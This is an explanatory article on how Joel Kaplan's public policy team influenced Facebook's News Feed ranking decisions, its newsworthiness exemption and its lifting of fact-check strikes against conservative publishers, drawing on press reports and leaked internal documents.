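# Joel Kaplan's public policy team and its influence over Facebook's integrity decisions

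## Joel Kaplan's team and its place inside Facebook

Joel Kaplan, a lawyer and former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, joined Facebook in 2011 and took charge of its global public policy team in 2014. The team lobbied legislators, answered regulators and looked after politicians who used the site. Under Kaplan it also gained a say in how widely Facebook's software distributed certain posts and in which pages the company penalised for spreading falsehoods. Newspapers began to describe that influence in 2018, and leaked documents later added some details. Critics inside the company said the team protected conservative publishers and politicians from rules that applied to everyone else. Kaplan told the Wall Street Journal in 2020 that he and other executives had approved some of the changes staff proposed, and that in vetting the rest he was trying to bring discipline and rigour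 to the process. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, and Kaplan has been its chief global affairs officer since 2025.

### Who did what, and who reported to whom

Staff at the Washington office that Kaplan joined at first taught members of Congress to use Facebook and received them at the office, because the company was then more concerned in the capital with its image than with regulation. Benjamin Wofford, who profiled Kaplan for WIRED, described this early work in an interview with Hendrix (2022), *One Man's Outsized Influence on Facebook- and the World*. The office then had little to do with what people could post. By 2018 its work had changed, and Fortune (2018) reported that Kaplan and other executives were busy with hearings before American and foreign governments.

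The content policy team writes the Community Standards, the rules on what users may post. Monika Bickert, a former federal prosecutor, took charge of it in 2013, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Monika Bickert*, and still held the post when Horwitz (2026) reported her departure in *Meta's longtime content policy chief Bickert leaving to teach at Harvard*. Facebook's *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018) described a team working in 11 offices, whose members included a human rights lawyer, a former rape crisis counsellor and an academic who had spent her career studying hate organisations. Lower-level employees and contractors applied the rules day to day. Removals that caused enough trouble went to regional managers and then to top executives in the United States, the Lincoln Daily News reported in October 2016.

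In 2017, Facebook set up integrity teams of engineers, data scientists and researchers to reduce fake news, spam, clickbait and fake accounts. They did much of this by adjusting software instead of deleting posts. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, named Chris Cox, then chief product officer, as the senior executive who championed the teams' work on polarisation. Guy Rosen, a vice president, oversaw safety and security, and Samidh Chakrabarti led Civic Integrity, the team that worked on elections and politics.

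The integrity teams reported to managers on the product side of the company, but the lobbyists and Bickert's rule-writers, unusually, both reported up to Kaplan. Wofford passed on an analogy he had heard, in which the Exxon Mobil department that set regional petrol prices had the same boss as the department that handled government relations. Prices might then fall in the district of a congressman with a close vote coming up. Twitter kept the two functions in separate reporting chains, as an employee pointed out in a comment under *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a memo that a departing Facebook data scientist posted internally in December 2020. Wofford also offered the charitable reading that anyone in Kaplan's position would have come under suspicion, because the job involved both deciding what politicians could say and keeping them friendly.

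### Ranking, strikes and repeat offenders

A user's friends, groups and pages produce more posts than the user will ever read, so software ranks them in the News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the site. Almost nobody sees a post near the bottom. For years the ranking depended largely on engagement, a measure that combined time spent with likes, shares and comments. Integrity staff could have the software score a type of post lower, which reduced its audience but left it online.

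Facebook handled false news partly through outside fact-checkers. When one of them rated a post false, the page that had published it received a strike. A page with two strikes within 90 days became a repeat offender and could lose reach and the right to advertise. An employee who thought senior staff should quickly review a fact-check or penalty could log a request, which the company called an escalation.

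Either tool can reduce one political side's reach more than the other's, even if the rule was written without regard to politics. In the United States, integrity staff found a larger network of accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left. Horwitz and Seetharaman reported that, as a result, even a measure against headlines like "You Won't Believe What Happened Next" reduced conservative material more in aggregate. Most of the later quarrels with Kaplan's team were over how the company should respond to such results.

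### A Republican in the room

Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer and a veteran of the Clinton administration, had known Kaplan since their first night at Harvard in 1987. She brought him to Facebook after Republicans won control of the House of Representatives, according to *Delay, Deny and Deflect*, a New York Times investigation by Frenkel, Confessore and colleagues (2018). Marne Levine, a well-connected Democrat, already led the Washington office, and Kaplan replaced her when she moved to Instagram in 2014.

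Kaplan spent all eight years of the Bush presidency in the White House, where he negotiated with Congress over surveillance law and immigration. The immigration bill failed because Republicans opposed their own president. A former White House colleague told Wofford that the defeat taught Kaplan the importance of keeping Republican support. The colleague was interpreting the defeat years afterward, but this account fits the advice Kaplan later gave at Facebook.

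Few of the people Kaplan advised shared his politics. Facebook's employees gave $5,171 to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and $1.1 million to committees affiliated with Hillary Clinton, according to a February 2020 Washington Post article reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News. Kaplan was often one of the few Republicans present when executives made major decisions, and his old friendship with Sandberg gave his warnings about conservatives more credibility. He also broke with the office's custom of sharing its leadership between the parties by hiring a fellow Republican, Kevin Martin, as his deputy.

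### The Trump video and the newsworthiness exemption

In December 2015 Trump, then seeking the Republican nomination, posted a video proposing to bar all Muslims from entering the United States. Employees protested at a company-wide meeting that the video broke Facebook's hate speech rules. Bickert drafted a document on the problem and shared it with Sandberg, Kaplan and other leaders. The Washington Post obtained the document and described it in an article that NDTV also ran, as *Mark Zuckerberg Wanted To Sanction Trump, Then Facebook Did This* (2020).

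Bickert set out four options: remove the video, make a one-time exception for it, exempt political discourse in general, or relax the rules for everyone. She listed the risks each option posed to the company's public image. She warned that a general exemption for political discourse could let in a flood of even more hateful imitations. Tucker Bounds, a Facebook spokesman, told the Post that the company never seriously considered relaxing the rules for everyone. Bickert said she did not recall the document.

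The only sources for Kaplan's own words are anonymous. Three employees told Frenkel and colleagues that he described Trump as an important public figure, argued that removing the statement could look like obstructing free speech, and predicted a conservative backlash, warning, "Don't poke the bear." In Wofford's account, Kaplan joined an emergency meeting by video from India and spoke first.

The accounts differ on the role of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive. Former employees told the Post that he expressed disgust in meetings and wanted the video removed, and that Kaplan helped talk him out of it. The Times reported that Zuckerberg asked whether Trump had broken the rules and then took no part in the debate. Wofford writes that he was absent from the emergency meeting and was briefed later. There were several meetings, so each account may be right about some of them.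 All three agree that Kaplan argued for leaving the video up, but the evidence that he personally changed Zuckerberg's mind is weaker.

The accounts also differ on whether the video broke the rules. The Post's sources said that senior leaders and policy experts had called it hate speech. Elliot Schrage, then in charge of communications, marketing and public policy, told the Times on the record that he had concluded it wasn't, and that he was trying to decide based on the legal and technical evidence. Bickert told the Post that executives thought Trump was advocating an immigration policy, not speaking about all Muslims. In 2018 Facebook repeated that the comments were "abhorrent" but within the rules, and added that it had treated Trump no differently from anyone else, Reisinger (2018) reported. That last claim is hard to accept in full, because two of the four options in Bickert's document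 were exceptions, and there would have been no reason to draft them unless someone thought the video broke a rule.

According to the Post, the executives settled on an allowance for newsworthy political discourse. It wasn't written into the rules, but it guided decisions for several years. In October 2016, Kaplan and Justin Osofsky, who ran global operations and media partnerships, announced a public version in *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards* (Kaplan and Osofsky, 2016). They said Facebook would start allowing more items that people found newsworthy or important to the public interest, even if these might otherwise break its standards. They discussed images of nudity and violence but did not mention politicians.

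Consistent with this wording, Bounds told the Post that Facebook added the policy after reviewers removed the Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. But the company was also dealing with a dispute over political speech. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2016) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Zuckerberg had overruled employees who wanted to delete Trump campaign posts as hate speech, and that some content reviewers had threatened to quit. The photograph may well explain why Facebook published a policy that month, but it does not explain the unwritten allowance, which by the Post's account began ten months earlier.

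Executives applied the exemption case by case until September 2019, when Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, announced that fact-checkers would not rate politicians' claims and that most of the Community Standards would not apply to politicians. The same month, Facebook's *Updating the Values That Inform Our Community Standards* (2019) added the newsworthiness exemption to the company's published values. Facebook scaled back its special treatment of politicians in June 2021 but kept a test that weighs a post's public interest against its potential harm, according to Fortune (2021).

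### Trending Topics and the move into ranking

Kaplan's involvement in ranking grew out of a different controversy from the Trump decision, in which his part concerned a single post and the rule that covered it. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published a claim that contractors running Trending Topics, a feature that listed popular news subjects, were suppressing conservative stories. John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Facebook asking for an explanation. Kaplan had a small team of Republican staff arrange a visit to headquarters for prominent conservatives, including the commentators Glenn Beck and Tucker Carlson. Seventeen attended, and one of them, the columnist S. E. Cupp, said that Zuckerberg, Sandberg, Kaplan and the board member Peter Thiel "mostly listened" (quoted in Poynter, 2016).

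Facebook spent two weeks investigating allegations of political bias in Trending Topics. Stretch (2016), the company's general counsel, reported the results in *Response to Chairman John Thune’s letter on Trending Topics*. Investigators interviewed current and former reviewers and analysed data on their choices. They found no systematic political bias, as reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates, and they could not substantiate any of the specific allegations of politically motivated suppression. Stretch did not rule out isolated misconduct or unintentional bias.

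The Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations* highlights Facebook's further admission that, before July 2015, its guidance had in some cases excluded or delayed popular topics that major news organisations were not covering. Such guidance was not explicitly partisan, but a story covered only by smaller conservative outlets would have had difficulty appearing in Trending Topics. Conservatives may therefore have had some cause for complaint even if no contractor ever acted from political motives.

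Facebook stopped using its lists of news outlets to judge topics, and later fired the contractors and replaced them with an algorithm. The Post reported that the feature then spread false stories in the months before the election, including one that Fox News had fired its host Megyn Kelly for supporting Clinton.

Horwitz and Seetharaman say Kaplan became more involved in ranking after this affair, which had hurt Facebook's reputation among conservatives even though the review had not substantiated the charge of bias. Wofford puts more weight on Trump's victory that November. People told him that Kaplan's power grew almost overnight after it. The two explanations are compatible, since the accusation had shown how much trouble conservatives could cause the company, and the election put them in charge of the White House and Congress.

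In December 2018, The Wall Street Journal reported that Kaplan had a say in whether certain News Feed products launched, a decision that engineers and product teams had long made. Rosen confirmed the general shift on the record, saying that teams were getting used to "having policy and product involved every step of the way". Kaplan's team exerted its influence mainly through launch review, a meeting of several departments that had to approve any significant ranking change.

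### Where the evidence comes from

A few newsrooms did most of the reporting. The Wall Street Journal followed its 2018 article with others in May and October 2020 and in September and October 2021. The Washington Post published long accounts in February and June 2020. Nieman Lab (2021) excerpted the Post's October 2021 article on the policy team's defence of a "white list" of favoured publishers. BuzzFeed News and NBC News reported in August 2020 that Facebook had removed strikes from conservative pages, and The Verge's *Facebook reportedly removed strikes from conservative pages after executive intervened* summarised both reports.

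These articles rely on current and former employees for accounts of what Kaplan said in private. These employees asked for anonymity, many because they feared retaliation or had signed confidentiality agreements. Reporters at different papers may have spoken to some of the same people, so two matching stories are not always independent confirmation. Internal documents are better evidence of what staff proposed and wrote at the time, but they also need careful reading. The December 2020 memo, which Politico obtained and Business Insider also covered, is one data scientist's argument, and the company never adopted it as a finding.

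The largest set of documents came from Frances Haugen, a former member of Civic Integrity. The Journal published the first stories from them, and in the autumn of 2021 members of Congress and hundreds of journalists gained access to research reports, proposals, presentations and staff conversations, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. Jeff Horwitz, the Journal reporter who led that coverage, also used the documents in his book *Broken Code* (2023). He told Hendrix (2023), in *Broken Code*, that he held more than 20,000 unredacted pages, many from parts of the company where Haugen had no direct experience, and that for the book he could ask the people who had done the work how it came about.

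## How the policy team reviewed changes to ranking and recommendations

A launch review began when an integrity team's engineers and data scientists proposed a change. They needed approval from engineering managers and from representatives of the public policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments, Horwitz and Seetharaman reported. If the departments could not agree, staff set out the competing views for Zuckerberg, who decided.

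Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director, helped set up the process in its early form, "Eat Your Veggies". She told the Journal that it arose from a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. After the 2016 election, she said, engineers trying to fix Facebook's perceived flaws "maybe over-rotated a bit". Rosen gave a different reason in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, which Facebook published in reply the day after the Journal's May 2020 article. He said critics had rightly complained that technology companies did too little to anticipate unintended uses of their products. Shepard's account better explains why lobbyists took part, because product and security specialists could have looked for unintended uses without them.

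Wofford told Hendrix that Kaplan led the sessions. Kaplan questioned engineers about the political consequences of their ideas, and people at the company said he could make almost any proposal seem foolish or lacking in necessary detail. Conservatives on the staff thought the engineers were idealistic progressives who did not understand what Republican control of Congress and the White House meant. The engineers resented the nickname. They thought Facebook was behaving like a child who wanted only dessert, and that they were trying to make it eat vegetables.

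Shepard described a process that sought consensus, but other people told the Journal that disapproval from Kaplan's team or the communications department could be enough to end a project. The departing Facebook data scientist wrote that, by December 2020, significant launches in News Feed, the separate News section and recommendations went through a review that included the public policy team. According to the memo, reviewers often focused on the effects on politicians and major news sources.

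### Why a neutral rule can have unequal results

A hypothetical example shows what the reviewers were arguing about. Suppose Facebook has 100 right-leaning pages and 100 left-leaning ones, and adopts a rule against misleading headlines that applies regardless of politics. Thirty of the right-leaning pages and ten of the left-leaning pages break it. If the software catches exactly those 40, three quarters of the penalised pages lean right. To reach equal totals, Facebook would have to spare 20 right-leaning pages that broke the rule, penalise 20 left-leaning pages that did not, or do some of each. A more lenient rule could leave the ratio unchanged. If it caught half as many pages on each side, it would penalise 15 right-leaning pages and five left-leaning ones.

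The example assumes that the software makes no mistakes. If it had wrongly flagged ten of the 30 right-leaning pages, correcting the errors would narrow the gap without favouring either side. An unequal effect is a good reason to check a rule's accuracy, but it does not show that the rule is unfair. The example also fits some ranking changes better than others. A user who shares hundreds of posts has broken no rule, and a company that reduces that user's influence is choosing what kind of News Feed it wants. Kaplan's demand that staff justify their changes is more persuasive in that case than when the change penalises publishing falsehoods.

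### Common Ground

Common Ground was a task force that worked on polarisation in 2017 and 2018, with Cox as its senior champion. Its data scientists found that some groups, often hobby groups, brought together people from different backgrounds. Other groups seemed to encourage members to fight, spread falsehoods or demonise outsiders. The team chose to address the vilification of opponents rather than police opinions or stop conflict. A 2018 document ruled out products that tried to change people's beliefs.

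Several proposals were modest. If two members of a parenting group fought about vaccinations, its moderators would be able to set up a temporary subgroup for the argument or limit how often people posted on the topic. The team also wanted Facebook to recommend a wider range of groups than users normally saw. Internal slides that Wofford described included a more ambitious plan to rebalance the news people saw.

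Kaplan called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", according to people familiar with his comments. He and others also worried some changes would affect conservative users and publishers more than liberal ones. The charge of paternalism had some basis, since the Common Ground team itself wrote in mid-2018 that its work would require Facebook to "take a moral stance". The evidence that Common Ground was a left-wing project is weaker. Wofford said its members drew heavily on Jonathan Haidt, a moderate social psychologist whom many progressives dislike, and that several of Haidt's former students worked on it. One progressive employee also had doubts about the changes, which she thought would have favoured a Martin Luther King at the expense of a Malcolm X.

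According to Wofford, most of the ideas that would have had the greatest effect in the United States did not get through review, and Zuckerberg weakened or vetoed some of the others. Concerns about growth were an obstacle as well as politics. The Common Ground team had warned that its proposals might lower engagement and described some of them as "antigrowth". In September 2018, managers reorganising the News Feed team told staff that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". Cox left several months later, after disagreements over private messaging, and Common Ground disbanded.

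Two related proposals from the integrity teams also failed. One was for a classifier, software that sorts posts into categories, to identify hyperpolarised content. Horwitz and Seetharaman reported that negative reviews from the public policy team stopped it. The other, which would have suppressed clickbait about politics more than clickbait about other topics, also failed at launch review. The Journal's sources described no specific objection to either, so the only explanation available is Kaplan's general defence that he was checking whether changes would work and what other effects they might have. That defence is plausible for the classifier, because "hyperpolarised" is hard to define and mistakes would have affected political speech, though staff could hardly have measured those mistakes without first building the classifier.

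### Sparing Sharing

Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, joined Facebook in January 2017 to lead the News Feed integrity team. Within months he was pushing to reduce the influence of hyperactive users, whose accounts were far more partisan than average. Some of these accounts were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were bots or were run by people working in shifts. Uribe's team championed a change called Sparing Sharing, which would have reduced the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. It would have affected the far right and far left most, and data scientists thought it would also make the site harder for spammers and foreign governments to manipulate.

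Kaplan and other senior executives objected that the change might hurt a hypothetical Girl Scout troop whose members shared many posts to sell cookies, people familiar with the comments told the Journal. Kaplan said he did not remember that example but had been concerned about publishers who happened to have enthusiastic followings. *A Gumshoe Reporter's Revealing Behind-the-Scenes Look at Facebook* (Barrett, 2024), a review of Horwitz's book *Broken Code*, recounts a more political objection from the book, in which Kaplan argued that the change would disproportionately affect conservative publishers and activists because hyperactive users were far more common among conservatives. He may well have made both arguments. Facebook could have tested the first by estimating how many harmless enthusiasts would lose reach, but neither account mentions such an estimate.

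The departments disagreed, so the dispute went to Zuckerberg in late 2017. He listened for ten minutes and told staff to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%. He also asked them not to bring him something like that again.

Horwitz and Seetharaman compared a user who interacts with 1,500 posts with one who interacts with 15. If every interaction counts equally, the first user has 100 times the influence of the second. Sparing Sharing would have reduced the influence of hyperactive users, but Zuckerberg cut its weighting by 80%. The accounts of the proposal do not include its formula, but a hypothetical example can illustrate the effect of the cut. Suppose the original proposal would have reduced the ratio from 100 to 50. If the effect shrinks in line with the weighting, the weakened version would reduce the ratio only to 90. Horwitz concluded in his book that this version was not going to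 change the platform in a meaningful way.

Uribe left Facebook, and the technology industry, within the year. He confirmed to the Journal that he had advocated the proposal, and said he left because executives focused so narrowly on how integrity changes would affect American politics. He agreed that proposals like his disproportionately affected conservatives in the United States, but said the opposite was true in other countries. Reviewers were judging changes to a worldwide product by their effect on one country's parties, a problem that the argument about bias tends to obscure. Facebook later had a published policy of demoting links that accounts shared at high frequency, though it is unclear whether that policy grew out of Sparing Sharing. Facebook dropped the policy in December 2023, according to Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*.

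### The late-2017 News Feed change

Objections to Common Ground and Sparing Sharing led Facebook to do less, but in another case objections reportedly led it to shift the effect of a change from right-leaning publishers towards left-leaning ones. In late 2017, Facebook was adjusting the News Feed to show less political news, and public policy executives were concerned about the effect on the right, including the Daily Wire, a conservative site co-founded by the commentator Ben Shapiro. Engineers then redesigned the change so that left-leaning sites such as the magazine Mother Jones lost more than originally planned, and Zuckerberg approved it. The Journal reported this in October 2020, citing people familiar with the matter, in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Now We Know Facebook Made Changes to Show You Less News*.

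Facebook replied that it had not made changes "with the intent of impacting individual publishers". It said many teams had reviewed the updates to make sure it could explain the reasoning to all publishers. The denial is narrower than the allegation, because engineers could have aimed for a balance between left and right without intending to harm any particular site. Mother Jones's former head of social media recalled meetings at the time in which Facebook executives predicted a modest loss of traffic that would not favour any class of publisher. Clara Jeffery, the magazine's editor, put the cost at $400,000 to $600,000 a year. The magazine was an interested party, and its estimate covers Facebook's changes in general, not the redesign specifically.

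Traffic figures for the following months are hard to interpret because Zuckerberg announced a larger overhaul of the News Feed in January 2018, to promote what the company called meaningful social interactions. The new system gave one point for a like and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz cited figures from the data firm Comscore comparing the first half of 2018 with the previous six months. Breitbart, a right-wing news site, lost 46% of its traffic, BuzzFeed lost 13% and ABC News lost 12%. Topix, a site known for local community forums, lost 53%.

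Breitbart's loss is hard to reconcile with Mother Jones' claim that conservative sites gained from the changes, at least if that claim covers all of them. The loss does not refute the Journal's report about the redesign. The figures count visits from every source, not only Facebook, and include the effects of the January overhaul. They also omit the Daily Wire and Mother Jones. Even complete figures for both sites would show only what happened under the revised design, while the allegation is that the original design would have treated them differently.

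Republicans did not think that Kaplan had protected them. In June 2018 Kevin McCarthy, then House majority leader, and Ronna McDaniel, who chaired the Republican National Committee, complained about the new algorithm at a meeting with Kaplan and other executives. Brad Parscale, Trump's former digital strategist, who also attended, said Facebook told them the changes were meant to counter what it considered misinformation.

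### The company's defence of its record

Replying to the Journal in May 2020, Rosen accused it of using "a couple of isolated initiatives" to suggest that Facebook did not care about polarisation. He wrote that Facebook's research had informed dozens of other changes. He said the company had demoted clickbait and spammy links, removed billions of fake accounts and restricted recommendations of pages and groups that repeatedly broke its rules. He added that it worked with more than 60 fact-checking organisations and that some of the steps had cost it revenue.

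Rosen's list is good evidence that launch review did not block everything. Horwitz and Seetharaman had already described partial victories for the integrity teams, including efforts to promote news that appealed to a broad range of users. But Rosen did not mention Kaplan, Sparing Sharing or the concern about conservative publishers, so his list does not explain why particular proposals failed.

Later evidence also undercut Rosen's first example, the 2018 decision to put posts from friends and family ahead of news, which he had cited as a way to reduce divisive content. Hagey and Horwitz reported internal memos in which Facebook's data scientists concluded that the change had made angry voices louder because it gave so much weight to reshared posts. Posts from close connections did become more trustworthy, but the researchers thought the harm from reshares outweighed that benefit.

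The memos also show that integrity proposals could fail for commercial reasons. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on integrity, proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook had already removed it for civic and health content. Stepanov told colleagues afterwards that Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it significantly reduced the interactions that the company was trying to promote. Kaplan's team does not appear in that account, so his objections may not explain every rejected proposal.

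### The veto on group recommendations in July 2020

In 2016, Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, reported in a presentation that the company's recommendation tools were responsible for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. Most of the activity came from the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features. In May 2020, Rosen listed tighter restrictions on recommendations among the company's achievements.

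Two months later, a further set of changes to group recommendations was vetoed. In the December 2020 memo, the departing data scientist quoted the written objection, which predicted that a noticeable drop in distribution would lead to high-profile complaints during the election campaign, including "accusations of shadow-banning and/or FB bias against certain political entities". (Shadow-banning means secretly limiting an account's reach.) This is stronger evidence than most of the evidence about the earlier disputes, because somebody at Facebook wrote down a political reason at the time. However, a critic chose the passage, and the memo may have left out other objections.

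BuzzFeed News published a long report on Kaplan's team in February 2021, and Slashdot's *Did Facebook Change Its Rules to Placate the Right?* reproduced part of it. The report says the team briefly blocked a proposal to stop recommending political groups before the election. This is almost certainly the July 2020 veto, because BuzzFeed took the example from the memo, which describes only one dispute over group recommendations. Both descriptions concern groups that Facebook suggested users join, not posts it inserted into the News Feed. BuzzFeed's version adds that Kaplan's team was responsible and that the block did not last.

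Facebook later said that it had stopped recommending political groups, but it was still doing so in December 2020, according to The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021). In the study, 7.9% of Trump voters received a recommendation for a fan group of the conservative commentator Dan Bongino. The company has since changed its policy again. Under Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, it may recommend political content in several places, including "Groups You Should Join".

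### "Correct the record" and "hate bait"

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes another dispute from before the 2020 election. Facebook already notified people who had shared false claims about Covid-19. Employees wanted to expand this into a feature called "correct the record", which would notify users who had interacted with other kinds of false news and direct them to a fact-check. Two people familiar with the conversations told the New York Times that policy executives vetoed the expansion because they feared the notices would go disproportionately to people who shared stories from right-wing sites.

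The other dispute was over "hate bait", posts that stay within the hate speech rules but provoke many hateful comments. Staff developed software to find and demote these posts. Facebook limited the software to groups after the policy team determined that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers, according to two people with knowledge of the discussions.

Rosen denied that political concerns had decided either case. He said that "correct the record" had been less effective than hoped. Facebook should have had data on this from the Covid-19 notices, but Roose and colleagues reported no figures from him. His argument about hate bait seems more persuasive, because a publisher does not write its followers' comments, and opponents could reduce a page's reach by filling it with abuse. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the people talking to the Times had no authority to make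 decisions. They could still have heard the reasons others gave, and the policy team might have raised the partisan effect even if Rosen's own reasons were technical.

That autumn, engineers also trained software to demote posts that users would probably consider "bad for the world". It worked in early tests, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version that left more of the objectionable posts in place, and Facebook approved it.

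A few days after the November election, as false claims of fraud spread widely, Zuckerberg agreed to a temporary change that gave more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers. CNN, NPR and the Times became more visible, while the pages that lost visibility included Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Rosen told reporters that there had never been a plan to make the change permanent. Wofford told Hendrix that John Hegeman, who oversaw the News Feed, had suggested keeping such emergency measures, and that Kaplan was among the more prominent people arguing against it.

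## How penalties against right-leaning publishers were reviewed and lifted

Launch review dealt with changes that could affect anyone's News Feed. Kaplan's team also took part in decisions about individual publishers after an outside fact-checker rated a post false and Facebook recorded a strike.

Officially, a publisher that disagreed with a rating had to appeal to the fact-checker, not to Facebook, according to The Verge. But large publishers, politicians and influencers also had contacts inside the company. According to an August 2020 NBC News report, carried in part by NBC Bay Area, employees who worked with these "partners" decided whether a complaint was urgent or could embarrass Facebook. If so, they logged an escalation, and senior leaders often decided within 24 hours what to do. They could let the strike stand, or remove it and leave the fact-checker's label on the post.

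*Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* found that engagement per post fell significantly after a website or group became a repeat offender, having published two or more links that fact-checkers rated false. Removing one strike could spare a publisher that loss and the advertising ban, even if the label stayed.

### Diamond and Silk

Diamond and Silk, two sisters who made videos supporting Trump, had previously accused Facebook of censorship after it warned them about "unsafe" content. Senator Ted Cruz brought up the warning when Zuckerberg testified in April 2018, and Zuckerberg called it "an enforcement error", according to the Post article in the Anchorage Daily News.

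In 2020 the sisters asked in a post how giving House members a raise, at a cost of $25 million, would help stimulate the economy. The coronavirus stimulus law did contain $25 million for the House's "salaries and expenses". But according to Naked Capitalism's *Wall Street Journal Provides New Evidence of Facebook Politically-Driven Intervention in Content*, a raise would have needed separate approval, which never came, and the money went to costs such as pay for furloughed food workers and equipment for remote work.

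A fact-checker rated the post false, which gave Diamond and Silk's page its second strike and made them repeat offenders. Before the sisters complained, an employee escalated the case, explaining that the partner was "extremely sensitive" and had been willing to go public about alleged bias. The sisters then appealed to the fact-checker, who changed the rating to "partly false", and Facebook lifted their repeat-offender status. An employee identified in the records only as "policy/leadership" then told staff to remove both strikes. iMore's *Facebook relaxed misinformation rules for conservative outlets to stop bias accusations* relays this account from NBC's report.

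The lower rating was defensible, since the $25 million was real. Removing both strikes is harder to justify. The earlier strike must have come from a different rating, and neither NBC's account nor the Journal's later one gives a reason for clearing it. The employee who logged the escalation was worried about what the sisters might say in public, which has no bearing on whether their post was accurate.

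Facebook did not dispute that the leaked records were genuine, but said they did not give the full picture. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company deferred to fact-checkers on ratings but was "responsible for how we manage our internal systems for repeat offenders" and could decide that a false rating did not warrant further penalties. By that account, staff broke no rule when they cleared the strikes, but publishers without a contact at Facebook were less likely to benefit from that discretion.

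### The early-2020 escalations

PragerU, a conservative non-profit that makes videos, posted several times that climate change had not decimated polar bears. Climate Feedback, one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, rated the claim false, which made PragerU a repeat offender. In late May 2020, a Facebook employee escalated the case because of "partner sensitivity" and noted that PragerU had 500 active advertisements. Facebook kept the labels on the posts but removed the strikes, according to the NBC passages in Techdirt's *Yes, Facebook Treats Trump Fans Differently* (2020). The mention of advertisements suggests that revenue, as well as politics, may have influenced the decision.

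Less is known about the cases of Breitbart and Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. *Facebook Fired An Employee Who Collected Evidence Of Right-Wing Pages*, by Silverman and Mac for BuzzFeed News, reports two messages from an employee. In one, from July, the employee wrote that someone had marked a Breitbart escalation "urgent: end of day", and that by the end of that day all the strikes against its page and web domain had been removed "without explanation". The other said that Kaplan had flagged a "partly false" rating on one of Kirk's Instagram posts for priority review. The Kirk message connects Kaplan personally to an escalation, but it doesn't show that he ordered a particular result. It is unclear whether he had any part in the Breitbart decision.

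NBC counted more than 30 escalations since February 2020. About two-thirds involved conservative pages, including those of Breitbart, Donald Trump Jr., Eric Trump and Gateway Pundit. CNN, CBS, Yahoo and the World Health Organization each had one. In his December 2020 memo, the departing Facebook data scientist described a narrower set of requests, which the public policy team itself had filed in early 2020 to contest repeat-offender designations. Most were for large conservative publishers, including Breitbart, Kirk, PragerU and Diamond and Silk. He concluded that such interventions in the United States had been "almost exclusively" on behalf of conservatives.

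The two counts differ because NBC's list covered a longer period and included misinformation escalations filed by anyone, including employees who looked after media partners. Adding the counts together would be a mistake because the memo gives no total and the same cases probably appear in both sets. The memo is better evidence about Kaplan's team, while NBC's list shows that mainstream organisations also used the process.

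The Washington Post later reported that Facebook had removed a strike from Donald Trump Jr.'s Instagram account for fear of a "backlash". Facebook spokeswoman Andrea Vallone did not directly challenge the report. She said the company withheld penalties in "rare cases" when a rating was not "appropriate or warranted", and that it had punished many of the pages the Post asked about, according to Engadget's *Facebook allegedly went soft on Trump allies who violated rules*.

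### Project P, Live Action and Alex Jones

Kaplan had argued about penalties for false news before Facebook had a strike system. After the 2016 election, staff on Project P, short for propaganda, found dozens of pages that had spread false news. Almost all were based overseas, sought to make money and leaned right. People familiar with a December 2016 videoconference told the Post that Kaplan said Facebook couldn't remove them all because that would "disproportionately affect conservatives". When a colleague pressed to remove the whole list, he replied, "They don't believe it to be fake news," and asked for time to write guidelines the company could defend. Facebook quickly removed a few of the worst pages and left most of the others up.

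Kaplan had good reason to want written guidelines, since Facebook would otherwise have struggled to explain why it removed one page and kept another. His concern about conservatives is less convincing. They made up much of the pages' audience, but the people who stood to lose their pages were mostly foreigners writing for profit. Kaplan declined to comment to the Post. The company said that global policy goals, not political calculations, guided its decisions, and spokesman Andy Stone pointed to its large investments in safety and election security since 2016, but neither statement explains what happened to the list.

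In 2019 the anti-abortion group Live Action posted a video claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. According to the memo, the fact-checking organisation Health Feedback rated the claim false, Facebook labelled the video, and Live Action lobbied for a reversal. Hope not Hate noted that the Republican senators Cruz, Josh Hawley, Kevin Cramer and Mike Braun also complained. Facebook then complained to the International Fact-Checking Network, which oversees fact-checkers' standards, that the fact-checkers had ties to advocacy groups. Facebook reclassified the video as ineligible for fact-checking under a draft policy that it apparently never released.

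The network's investigators upheld the rating but found that the fact-checkers should have disclosed their affiliations. Facebook therefore had a legitimate complaint about disclosure, but this did not make the video's claim true. When the data scientist wrote his memo more than a year later, the exemption still seemed to be in effect, and Live Action was still posting videos with the same claim. He blamed political lobbying, which fits the sequence he described, but he did not attribute the decision to Kaplan.

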